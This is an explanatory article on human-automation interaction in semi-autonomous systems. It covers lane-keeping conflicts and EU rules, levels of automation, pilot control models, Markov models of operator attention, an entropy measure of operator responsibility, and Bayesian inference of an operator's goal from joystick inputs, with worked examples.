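# Inferring a Human Operator's Intent and Modelling Human-Automation Conflict in Semi-Autonomous Systems

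## What a semi-autonomous system is and who controls it

In a semi-autonomous system, a person and an automated controller can both make decisions and act on the same machine. Examples include airliners with autopilots, remotely operated submersibles, cars with driver assistance, and software agents that work under a person's supervision. Research on such systems comes mainly from aviation, robotics and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of it concerns how the automation can estimate what the person is trying to do and what happens when the two act against each other.

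A car with lane-keeping assistance can illustrate both the problem of inferring intent and the problem of human-automation conflict. The driver sees a pothole and steers towards the edge of the lane to miss it. The car's camera detects the lane markings but not the hole, so the controller classes the movement as a drift and turns the wheel back towards the middle. For a moment, the two steering commands compete. The example raises the questions of what the driver wants, what information the driver and the controller each have that the other lacks, whether their actions clash or can both succeed, and which of them prevails if they clash.

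*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) reports a simulation close to this case, in which the automation has not detected an obstacle. The controller kept to its original path and tugged the car back whenever it deviated. The more weight the automation had in the steering, the worse the simulated driver avoided the obstacle. The driver did worse still when it did not allow for the tug and so did not steer harder against it. These results come from a driver model rather than from people, but *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) cites 2011 work by de Winter and Dodou on a similar failure, in which guidance forces on the steering wheel led to more collisions because they did not lead the driver around an obstacle within the lane.

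Regulators have met the same difficulty. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), which governs emergency lane-keeping systems, the European Commission states that these systems should correct the car's path only when the driver is leaving the lane unintentionally, but that current technology can hardly tell whether a driver means to cross a dashed line. It therefore requires only a warning at dashed lines, partly because needless interventions may prompt drivers to switch the system off. Manufacturers use whatever evidence of intent they can get, such as the turn signal, though a driver who swerves round a pothole may well not signal. According to *Lane Keeping Aid*, a page of Volvo Cars' owner's manual, the function neither warns nor steers while the turn signal is on.

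UN rules favour the driver when the driver and the system conflict. An older version of UN Regulation No. 79 on steering lets the driver override steering assistance at any time by deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road, though this is of little use if the driver has no time to act. The UN's 2024 regulation on driver control assistance systems leaves responsibility with the driver. Both regulations are available on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database.

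### Operator, automation, mode and intent

The operator is the person who controls or supervises the machine and can intervene. The automation is the part of the system that senses, decides and acts without a command for each action. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish automated processes, which follow a step-by-step sequence, from autonomous ones, which assess the situation and make decisions. They class a cruise missile as automated because people make all the choices before launch. Automation in the broader sense above includes both kinds of process.

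A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to inputs and events. A lane-keeping system may be active, switched off, or on standby because the turn signal is on. The system resists a turn of the wheel only when it is active, so a driver who is wrong about the mode will also be wrong about what the car does next.

An operator's intent consists of a goal, which is what the operator is trying to bring about, and a plan, which is the course of action chosen to achieve it. When a driver steers around a hole in the road, the goal is to keep the tyres out of the hole, and the plan is to move half a metre to the side, pass the hole and come back. Turning the wheel a few degrees is a single action and only part of that plan. Usage varies, and *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) reserves "intention" for a commitment to executing a plan.

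These distinctions matter because a system can infer one of the three and miss the others. A steering sensor measures the driver's action almost exactly but doesn't reveal the goal, while a navigation system stores the destination, which is a goal, but not what the driver will do in the next three seconds. Computer scientists therefore treat the inferences as separate tasks. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (2022) describes activity recognition as identifying what someone is doing from low-level data, goal recognition as identifying the aim behind a series of actions, and plan recognition as identifying both the aim and the full ordered set of actions, past and future. Even a correct plan may allow several next actions without determining which one the person will take, as the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out.

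*Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* states that one can in general infer a goal from a plan and a plan from a goal. Inferring the goal is easier from a complete plan than from its first half-second, which is all a lane-keeping controller has to go on. A driver may move towards the edge of the lane to pull over, to give a cyclist room, or because they are falling asleep. Most plan-recognition methods also assume that the observed person is unaware of the observer, according to a 2017 survey. But a driver who feels the wheel push back steers differently as a result, so the automation's action changes the evidence about what the driver wants.

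### Four ways to divide control

Under manual control, the operator commands every movement. In supervisory control, the operator gives instructions, watches and steps in from time to time, while the automation runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions. In undersea work, an early application, an operator on the surface can place a mechanical arm on a nut and leave the computer to grip, turn and pull, repeating the cycle until the resistance falls below a set force.

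In shared control, operator and automation act on the same control at the same time, as driver and lane-keeping do on the steering wheel. In traded control they take turns, and the handover between them can cause problems. When the operator of the undersea arm takes control back from the computer, the hand controller and the arm are usually in different positions, and the operator or the computer has to correct the mismatch before manual control can resume. One machine may combine several of these arrangements. For example, an airline pilot supervises the autopilot for hours, then takes back control to land by hand.

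### Levels of automation, and who may change them

The MIT report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) contains the best-known classification of ways to divide control between a person and a computer, a scale with ten levels. At level 1 the person makes all the decisions. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves; at level 6 it tells the person in time to stop the action; at level 7 it acts and reports afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the person. The scale orders systems by who chooses an action, who approves it and who is told about it. It has no obvious place for a system in which a person and a computer turn the same steering wheel at the same time.

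Tessier and Dehais object to such scales on other grounds. The 1978 scale leaves out the complexity of the environment and the machine's mission. Within any one level, the roles of person and machine cannot change, and a fixed number of levels cannot match the variety of situations that arise in a mission. Above all, the scales contain no rules for switching between levels. This last gap matters most for the driver at the pothole, who needs the car to drop to a lower level for two seconds and then return. An alternative is to assign autonomy task by task, but then somebody has to determine which agent is better at each task, which Tessier and Dehais regard as a problem in itself.

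Semi-autonomous systems also differ in who can change the level of autonomy. In adaptive autonomy, only the machine can. It can react faster than a person would, but operators cannot take over at will, even when they believe the machine is behaving wrongly. Adjustable autonomy leaves the choice to the operator alone, who can foresee trouble and step in early but can also step in late or by mistake. Mixed initiative lets both change the level. The EU's lane-keeping rules contain elements of each. If the car has an off switch, the driver must take at least two deliberate actions to use it, and the system may suppress itself when it detects a likely intended manoeuvre.

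Tessier and Dehais judge mixed initiative the most promising of the three, provided that designers tune it properly. They also note that one such model detects disagreements by letting people and machines compare their decisions, but its designers did not specify who should have priority when the two disagree. This is a question of authority, which is the right and power of one agent to control a resource in preference to another, and which comes in degrees.

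### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, argued that more automation makes these issues more pressing, even if the person has less to do. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony in her sense as a solution that increases the problem it should reduce.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator usually still has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

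People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. When a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they are made.

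Taking over is harder still. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may handle the process like a beginner. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. In manual plants, they would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must step in at once has no time to do this. The need to step in usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. In the same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having very high responsibility and very little to do.

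Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and ran no experiment. More recently, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 university students on a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to prevent "conflicts", which here means pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other, not clashes between a person and a machine. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would come too close. For the other half, it resolved the conflict by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

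Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it had missed, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of those conflicts they resolved, and the group with less automation raised more false alarms. The delay fits only part of Bainbridge's argument. No group worked without automation, so the study compares two degrees of automation and does not measure the effect of automating a manual task. The students had practised by hand for half an hour and then worked through three half-hour scenarios, which is hardly long enough for a skill to decay. Reduced attention or a poorer grasp of the traffic is a likelier cause, although Griffiths and colleagues did not measure the students' awareness of the situation. They did find that students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their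 workload was above their own average, which is consistent with Bainbridge's remark about the overloaded operator. The automation also failed one time in five, which keeps people on their guard, whereas Bainbridge was worried about automation that almost never fails.

### Bayes' rule and state models

Two pieces of mathematics recur in work on these problems. Bayes' rule is a way of revising a probability in the light of evidence. For each possible goal, take how probable it was beforehand, multiply by how probable the observed behaviour would be if that were the goal, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

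$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{behaviour})}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of every 100 unsignalled moves towards the lane marking are drifts and 20 are deliberate. The driver turns the wheel quickly and firmly in 10% of the drifts and 90% of the deliberate moves, which makes 8 drifts and 18 deliberate moves. If the controller detects such a turn, the probability that the move is deliberate rises from 20% to 18 in 26, or about 69%. Whether that is high enough for the controller to stop steering back is a separate decision, which depends on how much harm would come from allowing a drift and how much from resisting a deliberate move.

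The calculation covers only the goals on the list. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) explicitly requires the set of potential goals to be exhaustive and mutually exclusive. If the designer listed "change lane" and "drift" but forgot "avoid something in the road", the system cannot infer the missing goal from any amount of evidence.

A state model describes how a system moves from one condition to another. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions or events, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of the two. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) writes the rule as $\gamma(s,a)=s'$, meaning that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A planning program starts from a goal and searches the model for actions that reach it. Goal recognition instead starts from observed actions and a set of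 candidate goals, and looks for the goal that best explains the actions.

For a simplified lane-keeping system, part of the model fits in four lines:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Driver turns the signal on | Standby |
| Standby | Driver turns the signal off | Active |
| Active | Driver switches lane-keeping off | Off |
| Off | Driver restarts the car | Active |

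The last line follows the EU regulation, which requires the full function to be restored each time the driver starts the car. A driver who switched lane-keeping off yesterday and thinks it is still off this morning will feel the wheel turn back at the first pothole near the edge of the lane.

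## Modelling the operator and the machine as one system

The four-line lane-keeping model describes the car but not the driver. It can show that the system is active when the car reaches the pothole, but not how hard the driver will steer against it or whether the driver remembers that it is on. Engineers therefore build a second model, of the driver, and connect the two. The driver's output, a turn of the wheel, becomes an input to the car. The car's outputs, such as its position in the lane and the force on the wheel, become inputs to the driver. The resulting loop has properties that neither half has alone, so a stable car and a competent driver can still weave from side to side together.

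Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, review the operator models that engineers use, mainly in aviation, to check whether a design meets its safety requirements. This check requires models of the machine, its surroundings and the person. Engineers can model the machine because they design it, and knowledge of the setting helps them model the surroundings. Wang and Pinto consider the person by far the hardest to model. The available models reduce the person to a gain and a delay, to a set of states, or to an internal condition that nobody can observe directly.

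### The operator as a feedback controller

During the Second World War, the English engineer Arnold Tustin studied how gunners steered power-driven guns. He hoped to find a roughly linear relation between the error a gunner saw and the movement the gunner made, because the existing theory of automatic control would then also apply to people. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) summarised the results of three decades of such work in a report for AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group.

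In the basic experiment, an instructor pilot watched a screen that showed only the error, the gap between a simulated machine's position and its target. The target moved in a random-looking way, and the pilot tried to keep the error at zero with a small, stiff stick. The experimenters then changed how the machine responded to the stick. When the stick set the machine's rate of movement, much as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes, the pilot's stick movements were almost a scaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds. When the stick set the acceleration, the pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds. When the stick set the position directly, a different person with little training was at the controls, and that person's stick movements followed the accumulated error.

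In the notation of control theory, dividing by $s$ means accumulating over time, multiplying by $s$ means taking the rate of change, and $e^{-\tau s}$ means a delay of $\tau$ seconds. With $Y_p$ for the machine, $Y_h$ for the human and $K$ and $K_h$ for constants, the results are:

| What the stick sets | Machine $Y_p$ | Operator $Y_h$ | Delay $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | $K$ | $K_h e^{-\tau s}/s$ | 0.18 s |
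| Rate | $K/s$ | $K_h e^{-\tau s}$ | 0.14 s |
| Acceleration | $K/s^2$ | $K_h\, s\, e^{-\tau s}$ | 0.43 s |

The operator's behaviour differs in every row, but the product of the two columns has the same form each time. This is McRuer's crossover model:

$$Y_h(s)\,Y_p(s) \approx \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-\tau s}}{s}$$

Here $\omega_c$ is the crossover frequency, in radians per second. The loop corrects errors that change more slowly than this but has little effect on faster ones. The formula holds only near $\omega_c$, and it omits the small random movements that every operator adds, which McRuer and Krendel call the remnant.

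A designer can use the formula to calculate when the person and the machine will start to oscillate. A loop of this form becomes unstable when the delay exceeds $\pi/(2\omega_c)$, where $\omega_c$ is the crossover frequency. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2020) fits curves to earlier measurements of this frequency. For a target whose fastest component is 2 radians per second, the curves give about 4.6 radians per second with rate control and 3.3 with acceleration control. The longest tolerable delays are then 0.34 and 0.48 seconds. The instructor pilot's delay of 0.14 seconds with rate control is well below the limit, but the 0.43 seconds with acceleration control is close to it, and McRuer and Krendel's recording for acceleration control shows an almost regular oscillation. The comparison is rough because the frequencies and the delays come from different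 experiments.

The same arithmetic applies to anything the automation puts between the pilot and the machine. A filter that added 0.2 seconds of delay to the rate-controlled machine would bring the loop to the edge of instability unless the pilot made gentler corrections. But Tohidi and Yildiz note that people tend to make stronger corrections when a task demands close attention, which can set off the sustained swings known as pilot-induced oscillation.

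The model assumes a practised operator who gives full attention to one task, and a machine whose behaviour stays constant. It also takes as given that the operator is trying to reduce the error on the display. If an engineer applied the model to the driver at the pothole and measured error from the middle of the lane, the driver's deliberate swerve would look like bad steering.

### Estimating the model from stick inputs

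McRuer and Krendel found these delays by sliding one trace over another until the two overlapped best, which they admit was a judgement by eye. Software can instead predict the stick position from what the pilot sees, compare the prediction with the actual position and adjust the model to shrink the difference. Trujillo and Gregory, in *Wetware, Hardware, or Software Incapacitation*, a NASA paper, did this with a gradient method:

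$$\hat y = \hat\theta^{T}\Phi(x), \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = -\Gamma\,\Phi(x)\,(\hat y - y)$$

Here $x$ is the pitch command shown to the pilot, $\Phi(x)$ is a set of functions of it, $y$ is the actual stick position and $\hat y$ is the predicted one. The parameters $\hat\theta$ describe the pilot's current behaviour, and $\Gamma$ sets how strongly each error changes them. Trujillo and Gregory tested the method on recordings made while they varied the simulated aircraft's damping, frequency, gain and delay. With stick position scaled from −1 to 1, the mean error was 0.046, compared with 0.112 for a least-squares method that gradually discounts old data. Because they tuned both methods to each recording, these errors show how closely the methods can follow a known pilot, not how well they would predict a new one.

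In shared control, the algorithm in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024) also uses least squares to estimate how strongly the person reacts to the machine's state. It then infers which costs the person seems to be minimising and adapts the automation to them. Unlike the crossover model's parameters, these costs indicate something about what the operator wants. In *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, Bonner and Kirchner (2026) searched offline for the single model that best fits several simulator trials in which a person positions a quadcopter. *Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* tracks McRuer's parameters of gain and delay continuously for each axis of an aircraft, because changes in them may indicate a problem between pilot and machine.

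### The operator as a set of states

A gain and a delay describe a pilot flying by hand, but not one who has watched an autopilot for two hours and might miss a warning. For supervision, engineers often use a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state.

Suppose an operator is either attentive or inattentive. To use invented figures, an attentive operator has a probability of 0.1 of lapsing in each minute, and an inattentive one has a probability of 0.3 of regaining attention. Over a long shift, lapses and recoveries must balance. If $p$ is the share of time spent inattentive, then $0.1(1-p) = 0.3p$, so $p$ is 25%.

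The machine has its own chain, in which a fault occurs with probability 0.001 a minute. To join the two, the modeller pairs every state of the operator with every state of the machine. If lapses and faults are independent, their probabilities multiply. From an attentive operator and a sound machine, the next minute looks like this:

| | No fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.8991 | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 |
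| Inattentive | 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 |

Now suppose that the operator catches a fault with probability 0.99 when attentive and 0.5 when not. The rate of missed faults is

$$0.001 \times (0.75 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.5) \approx 0.00013 \text{ a minute},$$

or about one every 126 hours. Some 94% of the missed faults fall in the quarter of the time when the operator is inattentive. A safety analysis that treats the operator as an infallible backup gives a rate of zero, and one that leaves the operator out gives 0.001.

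The joint model also shows which improvements would help more. Training that made the attentive operator perfect would lower the rate only to 0.000125, while a display that doubled the operator's chance of returning from a lapse, to 0.6 a minute, would lower it to 0.00008. Neither the machine's failure rate nor the operator's average performance would reveal this difference.

If the automation can choose among actions, its half of the model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for each action. Wang and Pinto describe work by Feng and colleagues that combined a Markov chain for an operator with a Markov decision process for an unmanned aircraft. An algorithm then used the joint model to construct a controller for the aircraft that accounted for the operator's likely behaviour.

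Probabilities for human behaviour are often unavailable. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) works around this in a study of vehicles driving in convoy with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the one in front. The program runs three models in a loop. The environment model supplies terrain and hazards, the vehicle model handles speed and spacing, and the driver model derives fatigue from the terrain and the time at the wheel. Reaction time depends on fatigue and on how the driver gives commands, for example by speech or joystick. Reaction time and speed together determine the safe stopping distance.

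Shaikh and Krishnan found separate figures for some of these effects in published experiments, but no rule for combining them. They therefore wrote several candidate rules and tested them all with a model checker, a program that searches a model for violations of a stated property. If the convoy keeps a safe distance under every candidate, the result holds whichever of them is right. However, the true rule may not be among the candidates, and the checker searches only a limited number of steps.

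In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, so the modelled operator is as likely to recover in the tenth minute of a lapse as in the first, although a real lapse may deepen with time. Modellers can add states such as "briefly distracted" and "asleep", but every new state multiplies the size of the joint model. Wang and Pinto report that the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to search.

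### Attention and trust as hidden states

Long-run averages are enough to calculate missed faults, but automation meant to help during a lapse must estimate whether the operator is inattentive now, which it cannot observe directly. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the automation keeps a probability for each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each observation and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, including losses in later minutes. Hidden Markov models, which engineers use to recognise what procedure an operator is following, update beliefs in the same way but do not select actions.

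Suppose the automation in the example occasionally asks the operator to press a button. An attentive operator fails to respond in time on 10% of occasions and an inattentive one on 70%. Before a prompt, the probability of inattention is 25%. After a missed prompt it is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.7}{0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0.1} = 0.70.$$

The chance that the operator would miss a fault in that minute rises from about 13% to 35%. Assuming a loud alert reliably restores attention for a minute, it would be worth sounding then if a missed fault did at least 2,900 times as much harm as the alert. Without the missed prompt, a missed fault would have to do about 8,200 times as much harm. A full decision process would also include how each alert affects later ones, because an operator who hears many needless alerts may stop reacting to them.

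Wang and Pinto describe SEEV, a model of attention to displays. It calculates the probability that an operator looks at an area from how conspicuous the area is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often it shows something new, and how serious it would be to miss that information. There are fewer computational models of trust. In experiments with simulated process control, the psychologists Muir and Moray found that temporary errors by the automation reduced operators' trust even when the errors did no lasting harm, and that trust came in degrees. This favours a model with several levels of trust over one in which trust is either present or absent. In later models, trust affects how much the operator relies on the automation, and what the operator then experiences changes the trust.

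Researchers disagree about whether these states are real enough to model. Dekker and Hollnagel criticised the concepts of complacency, situation awareness and trust as "folk models" with more common-sense appeal than scientific basis. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, workload and trust, citing a large body of experiments and computational models. In practice, a designer can judge a hidden state by whether it improves predictions of what the operator does. Even if it does, something other than that state may explain the estimate.

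In a second experiment by Trujillo and Gregory, seventeen people flew a simulated aircraft while control surfaces stuck or moved slowly. An adaptive controller took zero, three or seven seconds to settle after the failure, or never adapted. Trujillo and Gregory fitted their estimator to each run and compared $\Gamma$ before, during and after the failure. It generally rose during the failure and began to fall afterwards. The differences between the three phases were statistically significant, so the estimator had detected a change in behaviour from stick inputs alone.

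However, a failure in the aircraft caused that change, and none of the runs tested an incapacitated or distracted pilot. Trujillo and Gregory suggest adding eye tracking, physiological measurements and data from the aircraft to distinguish problems with the pilot from problems with the machine. They also could not explain why $\Gamma$ did not rise most when the controller never adapted, even though the pilots then had no help with the failure.

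### How much of the outcome the operator determines

A joint model can also show how much difference the operator makes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an outcome $Z$ with several possible values, $H(Z) = -\sum p(z)\log_2 p(z)$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The operator's share is

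$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid \text{everything the automation measured, inferred and selected})}{H(Z)}$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once all the automation's results are known. In the model, only the operator can account for this uncertainty. A ratio of 0 means the automation's results fix the outcome, and 1 means the outcome is independent of them.

An automated adviser recommends "act" half the time, and an operator makes the final decision. If the operator follows 90% of the recommendations to act and 90% of those not to, the advice leaves 47% of the entropy in the final decision unexplained. If the operator follows 99% of each, that share drops to 8%, although the operator has the same formal power to refuse.

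Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator sees the classification, has separate information about the object, and makes the final decision to engage or abort. They measure each side's ability to tell targets from non-targets as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average signals from the two kinds of object. In their example, one object in five is a target. When the automation's ability is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share is below 20%, and when it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. The share is between 40% and 60% when the two are equally good, but rises to between 60% and 80% when they are equally poor, because the operator has little reason to follow bad advice.

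Those figures assume that the operator and the automation weigh mistakes the same way. If the automation is three times as able as the operator but their thresholds for engaging differ by more than a factor of ten, the operator's share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A rational operator relies less on a system that weighs mistakes differently, even when its information is good.

Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not by itself give that person much influence. This conclusion holds for causal influence, but a high score does not mean the influence is useful. An operator who ignored the adviser and tossed a coin would score 100%. The measure also averages over all cases, so an operator who steps in once a year to prevent a disaster scores almost zero. It also does not determine who is legally or morally to blame, which Douer and Meyer treat as separate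 matters.

### Testing the models, and where they fail

Models of manual control are fairly easy to test against what people do, since a joystick and a monitor can produce thousands of measurements in an hour. Tohidi and Yildiz collected such data to test their pilot model. There is less evidence for the other models. Shaikh and Krishnan state that they do not validate their driver model and that it serves to document their assumptions. Douer and Meyer assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the automation is, and left the comparison with real people to later work.

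Differences between people are one source of error. In Trujillo and Gregory's second experiment, $\Gamma$ depended on who was flying, and the 17 participants fell into six overlapping groups. The researchers suggest that pilots may have a small number of control styles, such as correcting continuously or waiting until the error has grown. If so, a system could identify a pilot's style instead of learning each pilot's behaviour from scratch, but the researchers still expect that it may need calibration for each pilot before a flight.

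People also adapt to the automation, which can invalidate a model that was accurate when the designer built it. Tohidi and Yildiz try to include this adaptation in a model of manual control. The operator's parameters keep changing until operator and machine together behave as the crossover model predicts, even if the machine's dynamics are unknown at the start. Their proof requires the delay to be constant, known and sufficiently short.

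Changes in how an operator supervises the machine are harder to model. According to Wang and Pinto, researchers have used complacency to explain why operators miss more of the automation's failures when it is more reliable. In the worked example, a tenfold cut in the fault rate should cut missed faults tenfold if the operator's attention stays the same. If having fewer faults to handle also raised the operator's inattention from 25% to 75% of the time, missed faults would fall only about 3.5-fold. A model with a fixed lapse rate would therefore overstate the benefit of the more reliable machine almost threefold.

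The most serious problem is that there is little data on the rare events that matter most. In the example, a fault coincides with a lapse about once in 67 hours, so observing a hundred such cases would take about 6,700 hours of work. If faults were a thousand times rarer, it would take 6.7 million hours. Wang and Pinto cite a similar estimate for self-driving cars, which would need billions of miles of realistic driving to establish their safety statistically. Experimenters can inject faults more often, as Griffiths and colleagues did, but this changes the behaviour under study.

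The estimate of missed faults depends heavily on the 0.5 probability of catching a fault during a lapse. If the true probability were 0.8, the rate of missed faults would be less than half as high, at about 0.00006 a minute, and if it were 0.2, the rate would be about 0.0002 a minute.

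## Inferring the operator's goal from control inputs

The crossover model assumes that the engineer already knows what the operator is trying to do, but the computer in an assistive robot arm usually lacks this information. For example, a person might sit at a table with a cup, a block and a canteen and push a joystick to the left. The computer could help with the reach, the turn of the wrist and the grip, but it must first estimate which object the person wants. Asking the person could be counterproductive, since *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which explicit communication made collaboration less effective. Some goals, such as the size of a bite of food, are also hard to put into a command.

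The alternative is to infer the goal from joystick inputs with Bayes' rule. The lane-keeping example gave the probability of a quick, firm turn for each kind of manoeuvre. A robot arm can be in too many positions for anyone to count how often people push left in each one for each goal, so the designer needs a rule that generates these probabilities.

### Noisily rational choice

The usual rule assumes that operators tend to choose inputs that serve their goal, but not always. The better an input is for the goal, the more probable it is:

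$$P(u \mid x, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(x,u)\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(x,u')\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the current state, such as the position of the robot's hand, $u$ is the operator's input and $g$ is a candidate goal. The value of the input for that goal, $Q_g(x,u)$, is the negative of the total cost of making the input and then continuing to the goal. The sum in the denominator runs over all the inputs the operator could have made, so the probabilities add up to one.

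The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the operator picks the better input. When $\beta$ is zero, all inputs are equally probable whatever the goal, so they give no information about it. When $\beta$ is very large, the operator almost always chooses the best input. In practice, $\beta$ accounts for everything the values leave out, including a trembling hand, an awkward joystick and a preference for a roundabout route.

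After each input, the computer updates its belief in each goal, $b(g)$, with Bayes' rule and uses the result as the starting belief for the next input. The prior, which is the belief before any input, may be equal for all goals or reflect habit, for example if the person usually reaches for the cup. The update assumes that, once the goal and the current state are known, earlier inputs don't help predict the next one.

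*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) uses a model of this kind, in which the probability of a sequence of inputs falls exponentially with its cost. The formula has no separate $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to 1. Doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the scale of the costs takes the place of $\beta$.

### Where the values come from

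Planning is one way to obtain the values. If each second carries a penalty of one unit, and the hand can reach the cup in six seconds after a left input but seven after a right one, the right input adds one unit of penalty for that goal. When the number of states is limited, a program can work backwards from the goal and add up the penalties along the best route from each state. A variant called soft value iteration allows for the operator's later inputs being imperfect too.

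A robot arm moves continuously, so Javdani and colleagues used a cost function simple enough to solve with a formula. The cost per unit of time is constant when the hand is far from a target and shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance when it is close. They chose this function because people moved quickly and steadily towards an object, then slowed down to line up the grip. A single goal can have many targets, since an object can be held in many ways. In one of their illustrations, a ball has 16 grasp poses, and the cost of reaching the ball is the lowest cost of reaching any of them.

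The other source is inverse reinforcement learning, in which people demonstrate the task and an algorithm looks for costs that would make their movements probable. This can capture preferences that a designer would not think to write down, such as keeping a full cup away from a laptop. It also captures the demonstrators' habits, which may not suit the next operator.

Some systems train a neural network to map signals directly to goals, without using values. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that such networks can be very accurate with enough data but often perform poorly on intents outside their training data. Probabilistic methods are easier to interpret but depend heavily on the accuracy of their models and priors.

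### A worked example

Suppose there are two objects, A on the left and B on the right, and the operator can push the stick left or right. A left input costs nothing extra for A and one unit extra for B, and a right input does the reverse. With $\beta = 1$, an operator who wants A pushes left with probability

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-1}} = \frac{1}{1.37} \approx 0.73,$$

and one who wants B pushes left with probability 0.27. Each left input therefore multiplies the odds on A by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.72. If the two goals are equally probable at the start, the belief in A rises from 0.50 to 0.73 after one left input, 0.88 after two and 0.95 after three. A right input at that point would take it back to 0.88.

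Both the prior and $\beta$ matter. If the operator rarely wants A and its prior is 0.10, three left inputs raise the belief only to 0.69. The effect of $\beta$, with equal priors, is as follows:

| $\beta$ | Probability of the better input | Belief in A after three left inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

If a designer sets $\beta$ to 3 for an operator whose hand shakes, the robot will assign nearly all the probability to one goal after three pushes, any of which may have been a slip. Reading the joystick frequently can also make the estimate overconfident. Javdani and colleagues' system runs 50 times a second, so holding the stick left for one second produces 50 inputs. If each counted as a full unit of evidence, the robot would assign nearly all the probability to one goal almost at once. The cost difference per reading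 therefore has to shrink with the time step, to 0.02 units if a one-second push is to count as one unit.

### When the goal is not on the list

Now suppose the operator wants a third object, C, which the designer did not include as a possible goal. C stands on a shelf above A, so the operator begins by pushing left three times. The belief in A is still 0.95, because Bayes' rule has only compared A with B, and A explains the inputs better. The rescaling step makes the two beliefs add up to one, so any probability that B loses goes to A, even if both are wrong.

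More inputs may not correct the mistake. Suppose the stick has a third direction, up, which adds two units of cost for both A and B. An operator who wants A now pushes left with probability 0.67, right with 0.24 and up with 0.09. Three left inputs still lead to a belief of 0.95 in A, because the new option makes a left input less likely by the same proportion for both goals. The operator then pushes up three times to reach the shelf. Up is equally unlikely for A and B, so the belief in A stays at 0.95 while the hand moves away from both.

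A now explains the inputs poorly. Three pushes up in a row have a probability of about 0.0007 whether the operator wants A or B. If the operator were pushing at random among the three directions, the probability would be 0.037, about 50 times higher. This comparison can reveal a missing goal because it measures how well the best listed goal fits the inputs, not how far it is ahead of the others.

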